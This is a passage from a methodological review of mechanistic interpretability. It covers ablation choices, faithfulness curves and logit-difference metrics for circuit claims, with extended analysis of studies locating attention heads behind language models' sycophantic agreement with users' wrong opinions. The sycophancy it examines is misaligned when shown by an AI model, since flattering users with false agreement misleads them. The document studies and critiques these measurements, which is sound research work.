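The replacement value mattered just as much. The circuits' average accuracy was between 0.42 and 0.96 with values from other prompts, which the algorithm had also used to find the circuits. It was between 0.14 and 0.68 with averages. With zeros, accuracy fell to near chance in the three largest models. A circuit can therefore be sufficient under the replacement method used to find it and fail under another.

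### Which heads two models share

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, traced one result to a detail unrelated to ablation. They trained models with 1,024 heads to predict the next step of short logical proofs. Training left all the weights free to vary in one model and held three-quarters of them at zero in another. Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from both, ranked the heads by how many circuit connections ran through them, and compared the top ten from each model. On proofs that both models solved, the overlap was 0.67.

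Many heads were tied, however, and the program had listed tied heads in numerical order, which put the same heads into both lists. Breaking ties at random, with the same circuits and scores, reduced the overlap to 0.03.

Sheng and Fu also intervened on each of the 1,024 heads separately, for each of nine tasks. They replaced the head's output either with an average or with its output on a prompt that had a different answer, and measured the change in the model's error. This let them check the ranking by connections, which had picked ten heads per task, or 90 in all. The table shows how many of the 90 were also among the 100 heads with the largest measured effects on the same task. Picking heads at random would give about nine.

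| Replacement | Ordinary model | Model with 75% of weights at zero |
|---|---|---|
| average | 31 of 90 | 46 of 90 |
| output on another prompt | 32 of 90 | 39 of 90 |

Heads with many connections were much more likely to matter than heads picked at random, but in the ordinary model about two-thirds of the well-connected heads were not among the hundred most influential. When Sheng and Fu ranked the heads by measured effect instead, the average overlap between the two models' top tens was 0.006, equivalent to one shared head in one of the nine tasks. The models may still solve the proofs the same way, because head numbers are arbitrary and two models may do the same job with different heads.

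A head's attention pattern depends on a query from the current position and keys from the positions it may attend to. Treating the query and keys as one part of the circuit rather than two made little difference in the main comparison, changing the average share of components in the circuit by at most 2.4 percentage points.

### States the model never met in training

Pandey restored a single head in Phi-4 while the other 1,599 remained switched off. Training shaped how the later layers respond to the states that ordinary text produces, so they may not respond sensibly to a state that lacks almost every head's contribution.

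Using averages or real outputs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An average may still be a vector that the head never outputs, and real outputs taken from different prompts can be inconsistent with each other or with the outputs of the remaining heads.

Normalisation can also distort the result. Suppose a head adds a vector of length 3 to a final state of length 30, and removing the other heads shrinks this state to length 6. Normalisation brings every state to the same scale, so the head's contribution ends up five times as large as before. The isolated head could then overshoot even if nothing in the intact model had been suppressing it.

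A keep-only test can fail even when the set of heads is complete, because the kept heads may have received inputs they could not use. A success is also weak evidence, because the altered model may produce the answer by a route that the intact model doesn't use.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often produce states outside the model's natural range. This can be harmless if the later layers respond as they would to a natural state, but it is harmful if it triggers a different computation. Distance from natural states alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

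To test whether they can detect the pernicious cases, researchers need examples in which the true mechanism is known. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes how to make them by adding pathways to a pretrained model. These pathways have no effect on the benchmark prompts, so the model's natural computation stays the same. If an intervention then works through an added pathway, its success is not evidence about that computation, and a good detector should flag it. The paper also reviews an earlier dispute over this danger, in which Makelov and colleagues showed that replacing part of a model's internal state can succeed through a dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues questioned how common this is in practice.

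### Different ablations for different questions

Miller and colleagues partly defend the variety of methods. They think a set of prompts doesn't have a single correct circuit, because the ablation helps define the task. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer that they could understand completely, because its weights were compiled from a program instead of trained. For each position in a string, it calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

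One connection in this model carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every string. Resample ablation replaces the connection's value with one from another string, which changes nothing, so the connection isn't part of the circuit under that method. It is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information. Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three search algorithms based on resample ablation against the circuit that is correct under zero ablation, and none recovered it fully. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections and compared all three with the circuit that is correct under resample ablation, and all three scored perfectly.

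The same reasoning applies to the Mary-and-John sentences. Zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes the model predict a name, and averages over similar sentences are appropriate if the question is only which name it chooses. The choice of prompts to average over matters as much as the type of ablation, because an average over ordinary web text, like zero ablation, would remove most of the signal that a name comes next. For sycophancy, averaging over prompts with both right and wrong opinions would isolate the response to the opinion, while averaging over unrelated text would also remove the signs that someone is asking for confirmation.

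This defence covers only some of the variation. Researchers would not deliberately ask what a circuit does when the averages come from seven sentences instead of a hundred. Miller and colleagues also say that if researchers specify a circuit's connections, they should test those connections, and that the test should take account of any positions they specify. Even when the question is clear, the answer may be unreliable if the intervention makes the model's later layers behave abnormally.

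### What to state with a score

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely, and Sheng and Fu add several details about how the circuit was chosen. Taken together with the other results above, this means that a report of a keep-only test should state:

- the model, the prompts and the intact model's own score on them;
- what stayed on, including whether the test kept heads or connections, at which token positions, and with which MLPs;
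- what replaced everything else, which prompts supplied the values and how many there were;
- the measure, the order of averaging and dividing, and the spread across individual prompts;
- how the researchers selected the circuit, including any threshold and the rule for breaking ties;
- how random circuits or heads of the same number scored under the same procedure.

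## Restoring heads one at a time

A keep-only test of a whole head set produces a single score, which leaves open whether the behaviour needs all the heads in the set or only a few of them. To find out, researchers restore the heads one at a time and measure the behaviour after each. Plotting the score against the number of restored heads, K, gives a faithfulness curve. The procedure is:

1. Score every head for importance and sort the heads by this score.
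2. Ablate all the heads and measure the behaviour. This is the starting point, K=0.
3. Restore the top head and run the same prompts again. This gives the score at K=1.
4. Restore the next head in the ranking and repeat.
5. Report the smallest K at which the score reaches a chosen share of the intact model's, such as 80%.

If the researcher restores every head, the curve must end at the intact model's score. Before that, it can rise, fall or exceed that score.

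The curve includes only one set of heads of each size. A model with 1,600 heads has about 1.3 million possible pairs, and the score at K=2 comes from one of them. The reported K is therefore the smallest number that worked with a particular ranking, and fewer heads might be enough with a better ranking.

### How the ranking and the stopping rule affect K

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, restored heads in a small transformer that identifies which jets, or sprays of particles from a collision, came from a top quark. The score is the AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen top-quark jet above a randomly chosen jet of another kind. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the intact model scores 0.979.

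The model's main layers have sixteen heads. Rai and Ganguly switched off all but one, then restored five more in order of how well each head's output repaired a corrupted run. In the table, L0H1 means head 1 in layer 0. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the ratio of the two AUCs after subtracting 0.5 from each.

| K | Head added | AUC | Share of the full AUC | Share of the AUC above chance |
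|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L0H1 | 0.868 | 88.6% | 76.7% |
| 2 | L3H3 | 0.892 | 91.1% | 81.8% |
| 3 | L1H0 | 0.905 | 92.5% | 84.6% |
| 4 | L0H2 | 0.909 | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| 5 | L1H3 | 0.947 | 96.7% | 93.2% |
| 6 | L1H1 | 0.953 | 97.3% | 94.5% |

At a threshold of 90%, the smallest sufficient K is 2 by the first measure and 5 by the second. At 80%, it is 1 or 2. The first measure is generous, because a model that guessed would still have 51% of the full AUC.

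Neither measure uses the model's score at K=0, which Rai and Ganguly do not report. They describe the first head as adding 0.868, but that would be right only if the model scored zero without it. A classifier they trained on the model's state before any of the sixteen heads had acted reached 0.918, so much of the information was available without those heads. Random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, which also suggests that this particular head contributes less to the 0.868 than it seems to.

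The ranking matters as much as the threshold. L1H3 comes fifth in the table, where it adds 3.8 percentage points, more than any other head after the first. But when Rai and Ganguly ranked the heads by the damage from removing each one, L1H3 came second, almost level with L0H1. If they had added the heads in that order, the curve might have passed 90% with far fewer heads. They believe L1H3 is useful only once the four heads before it are on. The curve fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because they never tried adding L1H3 earlier.

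Cut-offs also affect tests that remove heads from a circuit to check whether each one contributes. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), a study of how models keep track of entities, tested each head after removing others that did the same job. Wang and colleagues had mostly removed the whole group, but some groups in this study were so large that no single head could have made up for the loss of the rest. The study therefore ranked the other heads in the group and removed at most the top 30%. A different limit could have changed which heads appeared to contribute.

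### One head or 1,264

By some studies' counts, the same model can need one head for one task and over a thousand for a very similar one. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits that close parentheses in code. For example, "print(str(819" needs two closing parentheses, which the model can output as a single token. The researchers ranked the heads by activation patching and looked for circuits that scored at least 0.9. In GPT-2 small, a single head scored 0.96 when the code needed one closing parenthesis. When it needed three, the circuit had K=1,264 and scored 0.90.

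GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but Rai and colleagues count each head separately at each token position, so 1,264 is equivalent to keeping every head at almost nine positions. Their K values are therefore not comparable with those from studies that keep each head on at every position.

The score of 0.96 for a single head also depends on the rest of the model. All the MLPs stayed on, and the other heads' replacement outputs came from prompts that differed mainly in one parenthesis, so those heads still supplied most of the context. The score compares the right token's logit with the highest logit and reaches its maximum of 1 only when the right token has the highest logit. An average of 0.96 therefore means that another token had the highest logit on at least some prompts, but we can't tell from the average how many.

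K also does not simply rise with task difficulty. In CodeLlama-7b, a model trained on code, the circuit for one closing parenthesis had K=31 and the circuit for three had K=5.

### Four models that agree with wrong opinions

Pandey applied the procedure to sycophancy. The ranking is by the size of the difference in each head's average output between wrong and right opinions, which the paper calls the write norm:

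$$w = \lVert W_O(\bar v^{+} - \bar v^{-}) \rVert$$

Here $\bar v^{+}$ and $\bar v^{-}$ are the two averages before multiplication by the head's output matrix $W_O$, and the double bars stand for the length of the resulting vector. A length has no sign, so a head that pushes towards "No" when the opinion is wrong can rank as high as one that pushes towards "Yes".

A head can also rank highly just because its output vectors are large. In Gemma-3-27B, the outputs of first-layer heads were about a hundred times as large as those of heads in other layers and dominated the ranking. The top heads for sycophancy and for false statements overlapped strongly, but their outputs for the two tasks pointed in almost unrelated directions. Pandey excluded this model from the head-by-head analysis.

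Another ranking would have produced different head sets. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tasks share 21 of their top 32 heads by write norm. When Pandey ranked the heads by patching instead, the tasks shared only 3 of their top 15. The two rankings gave more similar overlaps in Gemma-2-2B, where the tasks shared 13 of their top 15 heads by write norm and 10 by patching.

For the faithfulness curves, Pandey restored only the shared heads, starting from the top of the ranking, and tested each K on 100 prompts with wrong opinions. The table gives the results for four models. The two peaks marked "about" are calculated by multiplying the reported ratio by the intact rate.

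| Model | Heads | Shared heads | Agreement when intact | Highest agreement at any K | Ratio | First K to reach 80% of the intact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 13 | 32% | 58% | 1.8 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 672 | 16 | 10% | about 79% | 7.9 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1,472 | 26 | 9% | about 10% | 1.1 | 8 |
| Phi-4 | 1,600 | 16 | 1% | 41% | 41 | 1 |

The 80% rule sets very different thresholds across the models. To pass, Gemma-2-2B had to agree with at least 26 of the 100 wrong opinions, the two larger Gemma models with at least 8, and Phi-4 with only one. Phi-4 agreed with 41, so it didn't pass by luck. But the last column would still show K=1 if the restored head had produced only one "Yes".

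The table gives little support for Pandey's suggestion that the number of heads needed depends on the baseline rate. The Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B baselines differ by only one prompt, yet one model needed a single head and the other needed eight.

### Dividing by 1%

Phi-4's ratio of 41 depends on a single answer, because the intact model agreed with only one of 100 wrong opinions. If it had agreed with two, the ratio would have been 20.5, and if it had agreed with none, the ratio would have been undefined.

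A Wilson interval shows how uncertain such a rate is. The 95% interval contains every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ prompts, with $z = 1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The more familiar calculation, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for rates near zero. For one prompt in 100, it gives an interval from −1% to 3%, but a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval runs from about 0.2% to 5.4%.

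Pandey reports a Wilson interval of 32% to 51% for 41 prompts in 100. That estimate is reasonably precise, but its ratio to the baseline is almost useless. Even if the 41% were exact, the ratio would be about 8 for a true baseline of 5.4% and about 230 for one near 0.2%. The absolute change of 40 percentage points is much more stable, and combining the two Wilson intervals gives a range of roughly 30 to 50. Pandey acknowledges that small baselines inflate the ratio and recommends the absolute change as the headline result.

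These intervals cover only the chance variation from sampling similar prompts. The baseline may also depend on the questions and how the researcher scores the answers. Gemma-2-2B agreed with 32% of the wrong opinions in this experiment, 28% in another and 52% in a third, which used a different part of the same quiz collection.

The absolute change is a better measure of how much an intervention changed the answers, but a large change doesn't make the restored heads faithful. If faithfulness means being close to the intact model, 41% against 1% is a poor match. Gemma-2-9B is worse, with a gap of about 69 points at its peak. Gemma-2-27B is the closest match in the table, with a peak within about one prompt of the intact rate, although its ratio of 1.1 looks the least impressive.

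The peak is also the highest of several uncertain rates, one for each value of K, so it tends to be an overestimate. Each rate near 41% has a standard error of about 5 points. For Phi-4, the peak equals the rate at K=1, so restoring the other fifteen shared heads never raised agreement above that rate. For Gemma-2-2B, the peak came at K=2, with eleven shared heads still to restore.

Both curves would fall back to the intact rates if Pandey restored all the model's heads, so some of the heads restored after the peak must suppress agreement. Pandey does not report the rates between the peak and that end point, so we cannot tell whether these heads belong to the shared set. The missing rates include the one with the whole shared set restored, which would be the direct keep-only test of the proposed circuit.

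### The missing starting point

The 40-point change in Phi-4 is the difference between the model with one head restored and the intact model. The effect of restoring that head is the agreement rate at K=1 minus the rate at K=0, but Pandey does not report the K=0 rate for any of the four models in the table.

The model's structure limits what the missing rate could be. Suppose that the ablation inserts the same values for every prompt, as zero ablation and mean ablation do. With all the heads off, nothing can carry the question or the opinion to the last position. The prompts all end with the same words, so the model must give every prompt the same answer, and agreement at K=0 must be either 0% or 100%. (Resample ablation would allow rates in between, and Pandey doesn't specify the kind of ablation used for the curves.)

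If the fully ablated model never answered "Yes", restoring the head turned 41 answers from "No" to "Yes". If it always answered "Yes", restoring the head turned 59 answers from "Yes" to "No", leaving 41% as "Yes". The first possibility may be more likely, since the fully ablated Mistral-7B preferred "No", but another model could prefer "Yes" when fully ablated.

The evidence is better for Gemma-2-2B because its first K was 2. At K=1 the model must have agreed with no more than 25 of the 100 wrong opinions, so restoring the second head raised agreement by at least 33 percentage points.

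With constant replacement values, Phi-4's answers at K=1 could differ between prompts only because of what the restored head carried. The head need not have carried a signal that the opinion was wrong. Pandey found that in the intact Gemma-2-2B, the top shared heads attend to punctuation and template words such as "Am" and "correct", whether the opinion is right or wrong. Information about correctness has apparently reached those positions by the time these heads attend to them.

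Other heads have to bring information about Sydney or Australia to the word "Am", so when they are all off, the state at that word contains none. If Phi-4 works like Gemma-2-2B, a single restored head could not have received its usual signal, and the answers may have varied with something incidental, such as the wording or length of the question. This argument would not apply if Pandey had copied the head's output from an intact run instead of letting the head recompute it.

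### A general tendency to say yes

Every prompt used for the curves contains a wrong opinion, so every "Yes" counts as sycophancy. The curves would look the same if the restored heads made the model say "Yes" more often regardless of the opinion. In the table, the 1% and 41% come from Phi-4 and the other figures are invented.

| Model | "Yes" to wrong opinions | "Yes" to right opinions |
|---|---|---|
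| intact | 1% | 97% |
| one head restored, still sensitive to the opinion | 41% | 99% |
| one head restored, insensitive to the opinion | 41% | 41% |

In the second row, the model still distinguishes right opinions from wrong ones but accepts the wrong ones much more often. In the third row, it no longer distinguishes them, and it answers "Yes" to two in five prompts for some other reason. Only the third column separates these cases, and Pandey doesn't report it. Even the second row could reflect a preference for the word "Yes" instead of deference to the user. Changing the last sentence of the prompt to "Am I wrong?" would test this, because agreeing with the user would then require a "No".

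The heads may well affect the word directly. Pandey examined which tokens the direction that separates wrong from right opinions in Gemma favours. One end raises the scores of words such as "none" and "neither", and the other raises "yes", "yep" and "agreed". A head that writes along this direction could make a damaged model output "Yes" even if the head had received no information about whether the opinion was right.

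Results for other single heads would also help, because if many of Phi-4's 1,600 heads could each produce about 40% agreement when restored alone, the top-ranked head would not be special. Pandey includes no such comparison for the curves. A separate experiment trained models to be less sycophantic, and half of its prompts contained correct opinions so that the models would not learn to disagree with everything. The faithfulness curves also need an even mix of prompts with correct and incorrect opinions.

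### Removing the heads also raises agreement

In another experiment, Pandey set the outputs of Gemma-2-2B's 13 shared heads to zero and left the rest of the model intact. Agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%. The model's accuracy in judging statements true or false hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the model needs these heads to resist the user but not to evaluate facts.

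The stable accuracy makes a general breakdown unlikely. It doesn't rule out a new preference for "Yes", because the answers in the factual task are "True" and "False".

Agreement rises when all 13 heads are removed, and also when two of them are restored in a model with no other heads. One possible explanation for both results is that the shared set contains heads with opposite effects, which the write norm can't distinguish. Suppose that on one prompt the top two heads contribute +1.5 to the logit difference, the other eleven contribute −4.5 and the rest of the model contributes +2.0. The intact model has a logit difference of −1.0 and answers "No". Removing all 13 heads leaves +2.0, so the answer becomes "Yes". If the logit difference is −1.0 with every head in the model ablated, restoring only the top two raises it to +0.5, which also gives "Yes".

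Alternatively, the same heads may have different effects in the two experiments. In the first, they are missing from a model whose other 195 heads work normally. In the second, they work in the unnatural state left by ablating all the others. The rate with all 13 heads restored would help to decide between these explanations. In the invented example, that rate would be low because the eleven opposing heads would be back. Phi-4 raises the same question, because zeroing its shared heads also moved the logit difference towards agreement.

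Zeroing the 13 shared heads is also a keep-only test of the other 195. Those 195 heads produced 81% agreement, 2.9 times the baseline of 28%, while the shared heads reached a ratio of at most 1.8. By this measure, the rest of the model is more clearly sufficient for sycophancy than the proposed circuit is. The shared heads can produce agreement when isolated, but in the intact Gemma-2-2B, together they reduce it.

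In Qwen3-8B, the effect had the opposite sign. The intact model agreed with every wrong opinion, and zeroing its 25 shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points. Heads chosen by the same rule therefore restrain agreement in one model and support it in another. Pandey attributes this difference to the different balance from which each model starts. Qwen3-8B's factual accuracy stayed at 50%, but that is chance level, so the intervention had no above-chance accuracy to reduce.

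### When several sets are sufficient

If a model contains more than one set of heads that can do a job, a small K doesn't identify the set the model relies on. Rai and colleagues found an example in Pythia-6.9b. They multiplied the outputs of selected heads in an otherwise intact model to make it better at closing four parentheses. Two non-overlapping sets of four heads each brought accuracy close to 100%. One set came from a ranking by patching and the other from a ranking by how reliably each head's own output favoured the right token.

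Rai and colleagues also found that adding heads to a set can reduce accuracy even when those heads are important for the task. Amplifying ten heads in GPT-2 Medium raised its accuracy to almost 100%. Amplifying five more, which patching had identified as important at earlier token positions, reduced accuracy to 4%. Amplifying heads is different from restoring them after ablation, but this result is another reason not to assume that a curve will keep rising as K grows.

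Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, built redundancy into the definition of a circuit. They look for the smallest set of heads of which any K are enough to restore performance. K is therefore not the size of the set, and the heads outside the set stay on throughout. Write S for the score, M for the intact model and B for the model without the candidate heads. Performance counts as restored when the score reaches

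$$S(B) + \epsilon\,\big(S(M) - S(B)\big)$$

This threshold includes the starting score, which the sycophancy and jet curves lack. However, the share $\epsilon$ was only 0.25 in the experiments on Gemma-9B. On a grammar task, the intact model scored 0.86 and the model without the candidate heads scored 0.50, so restoring any ten heads from the set had to raise the score only to 0.59. A share of 0.80 would have required a score of 0.79.

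The condition that any K heads must suffice is too demanding to check in full, since a set of 30 heads has about 30 million subsets of ten. Chowdhary and colleagues first find the layers whose removal does the most damage, then draw random subsets of heads from those layers, ten subsets at a time. If the worst subset falls short of the threshold, they discard its heads. If it passes, they try smaller subsets, down to ten heads. The search may miss some failing subsets, although their analysis suggests that the chance of this falls quickly with more samples.

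Chowdhary and colleagues score a set of heads by training a probe on the final layer's state and recording how well it separates, for example, grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. A set can therefore pass even if the model gives the same answer to both kinds of sentence. Their search selected partly different heads over 20 trials, and they suggest that each task may have several distinct circuits that work equally well.

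## What a shift in the logit difference shows

Agreement rates can miss the effect of an intervention. Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong opinion in Pandey's test, and mean-ablating its shared heads left the rate at 100%. When Pandey patched the same heads, the logit difference shifted by −0.31, more than chance would easily explain. Circuit researchers favour the logit difference because it detects such partial effects. But this sensitivity also makes a shift hard to interpret, because switching off almost any part of a model changes its logits.

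### Contributions that add up

Each head adds a vector to the final state, so its direct contribution to the logit difference is a single number. The contributions sum to the total:

$$LD = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(d \cdot x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} d \cdot h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} d \cdot m\Big) + b$$

Here $d$ is the fixed vector for "Yes" minus the fixed vector for "No", $\sigma$ is the scale by which normalisation divides the final state, and $b$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the prompt. A head pushes towards "Yes" if its output points along $d$, and towards "No" if it points the opposite way. A head that raises both tokens equally contributes nothing to the logit difference.

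As with single logits, the sum is exact only while σ stays fixed. In the Sydney example, if removing the head that contributes −3.0 shrank σ by a tenth, the rest of the model would contribute about +2.2 instead of +2.0, and the shift would be 3.2 instead of 3.0. That error is tolerable, but switching off most of the model can make it very large.

The sum also leaves out a head's effects on later components. A head that writes only to positions before the last has a direct contribution of zero, but removing it may still shift the logit difference a lot. The measured shift includes both the head's direct contribution and its effects on later components.

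Nanda describes the logit difference as "linear-ish" in the final state and uses this to estimate the effects of patches without running them. The estimate multiplies the change in a component's output by the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference responds to small changes in that output. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate every patch. According to Nanda, the estimates are decent for single heads but bad for the whole residual stream, so we should expect the logit difference to be nearly linear only for small changes.

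The constant $b$ can favour one candidate. In GPT-2 small it raises "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", when the total logit difference is only about 3. Nanda cancels this bias by averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped. The bias also cancels in any shift, because it is the same before and after the intervention.

### The same shift in other measures

The logit difference equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities, but the probability of a single token behaves differently. Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the only possible tokens and an intervention raises the logit difference by 1. The last column of the table is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the intervention.

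| Logit difference | Probability of "Yes" | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 to −3.6 | 1.0% to 2.7% | +1.7 points | +0.98 | 0.007 |
| 0 to 1 | 50% to 73% | +23 points | +0.38 | 0.120 |
| 4.6 to 5.6 | 99.0% to 99.6% | +0.6 points | +0.006 | 0.004 |

A head that adds 1 to the logit difference would look important on the middle prompt and almost useless on the last, although it does the same thing on both. Log-probability tracks the shift well while "Yes" is unlikely, but can barely rise once "Yes" is nearly certain. KL divergence also depends on the starting point, and because it is never negative, it can't show whether the head pushed towards "Yes" or "No".

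GPT-2 small has two negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the right name. Zhang and Nanda detected both using the logit difference but missed one using probability. They patched each head's output from a clean run into a corrupted one and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. In the corrupted run, the clean prompt's right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The threshold was −0.027, and the missed head scored −0.022.

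They then strengthened the corruption by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, which left the original correct name with a probability of 0.0005. They could still detect both negative heads using the logit difference, but now detected neither using probability.

The choice of measure can also change where a computation seems to happen. Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" to test the idea that the model recalls a fact at the last token of its subject. When they measured probability, the effects at that token totaled 4.33 times those at the middle tokens of the subject, which strongly supports the idea. When they measured the logit difference, the ratio was 1.22, which gives it little support.

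Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for locating components and advise against using probability. They consider the KL divergence a reasonable alternative. Their experiments covered models of up to 6 billion parameters, but the problem with probability is arithmetical and doesn't depend on model size.

### Why an automatic search uses KL divergence

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) preferred the KL divergence for their search algorithm, ACDC. The algorithm works back from the output one connection at a time and cuts each connection whose removal raises the KL divergence from the intact model by less than a chosen threshold.

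The KL divergence has two advantages over the logit difference. It works for any next-token prediction, because nobody has to choose the candidate answers. Its minimum is also zero, so a partial circuit can't overshoot it, whereas a partial circuit can overshoot the intact model's logit difference. In an early version of the search that maximised the logit difference on the Mary-and-John task, Conmy and colleagues saw partial circuits range from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with about 3.6 for the intact model. If the search instead tries to match the model's value, a component that raises the logit difference looks useful while the partial circuit is below that value and harmful once it is above. The resulting circuit then depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm tests the connections.

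Their results support this choice for ACDC but not for every method. They compared the connections each search found with the circuit Wang and colleagues had found by hand, using the AUC, for which 1 is a perfect match. ACDC scored 0.869 with the KL divergence and 0.589 with the logit difference. A method that ranks components by gradients scored slightly higher with the logit difference (0.836) than with the KL divergence (0.789).

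Negative heads are a problem for both measures in such a search. Cutting a negative head raises the logit difference, so a search that maximises this measure always discards it. Conmy and colleagues recovered these heads with the KL divergence, but only at a very low threshold. Zhang and Nanda could still detect negative heads with the logit difference because they measured each head's effect and looked at its sign, whereas a maximising search treats every increase as an improvement.

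Claims about sycophancy are usually about the direction in which heads push, so testing them requires the logit difference. The same run also gives the KL divergence, so reporting both takes almost no extra work.

### What the number leaves open

In the invented examples below, three interventions on the Sydney prompt each raise the logit difference by 0.8, but they have very different effects on the model. The probabilities are calculated as if the three tokens were the only ones possible.

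| State of the model | "Yes" | "No" | "Actually" | Logit difference | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact | 11.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 | −1.0 | 26% |
| "Yes" rises | 11.8 | 12.0 | 9.0 | −0.2 | 44% |
| "No" falls | 11.0 | 11.2 | 9.0 | −0.2 | 42% |
| both fall | 8.0 | 8.2 | 9.0 | −0.2 | 20% |

A head that promotes "Yes" and a head that suppresses "No" may work by different mechanisms, but both can shift the logit difference in the same way. In the last row, the logit difference shifted in favour of "Yes", even though "Yes" became less likely and "Actually" became the most likely token. Reporting the log-probability of each candidate would distinguish these cases. Raw logits are less reliable because adding the same amount to every token's logit changes them without changing the model's predictions.

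A shift of 0.5 is large if the clean and corrupted runs are 1 apart but small if they are 20 apart, so the share of the gap closed is easier to compare between models. When Pandey patched the 24 shared heads in Mistral-7B, the patch closed 19.4% of the gap, compared with 1.0% for random heads. The share becomes unstable if the two runs hardly differ, because it is then divided by a very small number, as Phi-4's ratio of 41 was.

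The average logit difference can shift one way even when some prompts move the other way. Something like this may have happened when Pandey tested contested opinions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Zeroing four heads in Gemma-2-2B shifted the average logit difference by 0.25 towards agreement, with a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.31. Yet the share of the 200 prompts on which the model agreed fell by 2 percentage points, or four prompts, though the interval for that fall just reaches zero. If both figures describe the same runs, a few prompts moved far enough towards disagreement to change the answer, or the model began to answer them with a third token.

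### How far other heads shift it

A shift in the logit difference is hard to interpret mainly because interventions unrelated to the proposed circuit can also cause one. In Qwen2.5-72B, Pandey ablated 16 MLPs one at a time and measured the effect on 100 sycophancy prompts. For 13 of them, the 95% interval for the shift excluded zero. Nine of these ablations moved the model towards agreement and four moved it away. The largest shift, +4.70, came from ablating an MLP near the end of the model. With 16 tests, one or two of the smaller effects could be due to chance, but most could not.

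In the opinion experiment on Qwen3-8B, zeroing the 23 heads under study shifted the logit difference by only 0.06. Pandey reports a margin of −0.46 between these heads and random ones, which implies that zeroing random heads shifted it more, by about 0.52.

General damage can also shift the logit difference in a predictable direction. If the damage makes the model equally likely to answer "Yes" or "No", the logit difference moves to zero. A model that normally rejects wrong opinions then appears more sycophantic, even if the damaged heads had no role in agreement.

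A head with larger weights can write larger vectors, so removing it may cause more disturbance regardless of its function. Pandey therefore compared the shared heads with other heads whose output matrices had the same norm, a measure of the size of the weights. The table gives the shifts in the logit difference, with positive values meaning more agreement. Pandey calls this a patching experiment but labels the results "zeroed - baseline", so they appear to be the effects of zeroing the heads. The last column is calculated from the other two.

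| Model | Shared heads | Shift from shared heads | Shift from matched heads | Matched shift as a share of shared shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | +3.91 | +0.61 | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | +0.45 | +0.31 | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | −1.64 | −0.01 | 1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23 | +8.47 | +2.98 | 35% |
| Phi-4 | 16 | +0.99 | −0.56 | opposite direction |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | +4.60 | +0.17 | 4% |

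The Mixtral row shows why a raw shift is not enough to identify a circuit. Mixtral's matched heads, which Pandey chose only for the size of their weights, moved the logit difference by 2.98, more than the shared heads did in Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B or Phi-4. Taken alone, that shift would look like strong evidence that the matched heads form a sycophancy circuit.

In Mistral-7B, the matched heads produced over two-thirds of the shared heads' 0.45 shift in the logit difference. The remaining margin is about 0.15, and Pandey doesn't give an interval for it or say how many matched sets were compared. A different matched set might have produced as large a shift as the shared heads. Random heads matched only in number produced a shift of just 0.01, so the shared heads' effect looks large and specific against that weaker control. The patching result for Mistral-7B, 19.4% against 1.0%, doesn't show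 whether the effect is specific to the shared heads, because Pandey describes the control heads only as random.

The Llama-3.3-70B result is much harder to dismiss. The shared heads shift the logit difference about 27 times as far as the matched heads do, and ordinary variation between sets of matched heads is unlikely to be that large. Gemma-2-2B is also a fairly strong case, with the shared heads shifting the logit difference more than six times as far as the matched heads.

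Pandey's conclusion that the comparison rules out the size of the heads' outputs as the cause goes slightly too far. The norm of the output matrix limits how large a head's output can be for a given input, but the actual output also depends on what the head reads from the prompt. The shared heads qualified because their average outputs differed strongly between right and wrong opinions, so they may have been more active on these prompts than the matched heads, in which case zeroing them would remove larger vectors. A stricter comparison would match heads by the size of their outputs on the test prompts. Even for Llama-3.3-70B, then, the result shows that these heads matter much more to the logit difference than others with similar weights, but not how much of the effect comes from the content of their outputs and how much from the size.

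### Reporting a shift

The raw shift should be reported with the logit differences before and after the intervention and the order of subtraction. Without these, readers may be unable to relate one result to another. Pandey reports that patching the shared heads closed 13.1% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs in Llama-3.1-70B and 13.2% in Llama-3.3-70B. The raw shifts reported for patching these models are −0.74 and +3.73. If the percentages and raw shifts described the same runs, the gaps would be about −5.6 and +28, which is implausible for two versions of one model. They probably come from different experiments or follow different definitions, which the logit differences of the unpatched runs would clarify.

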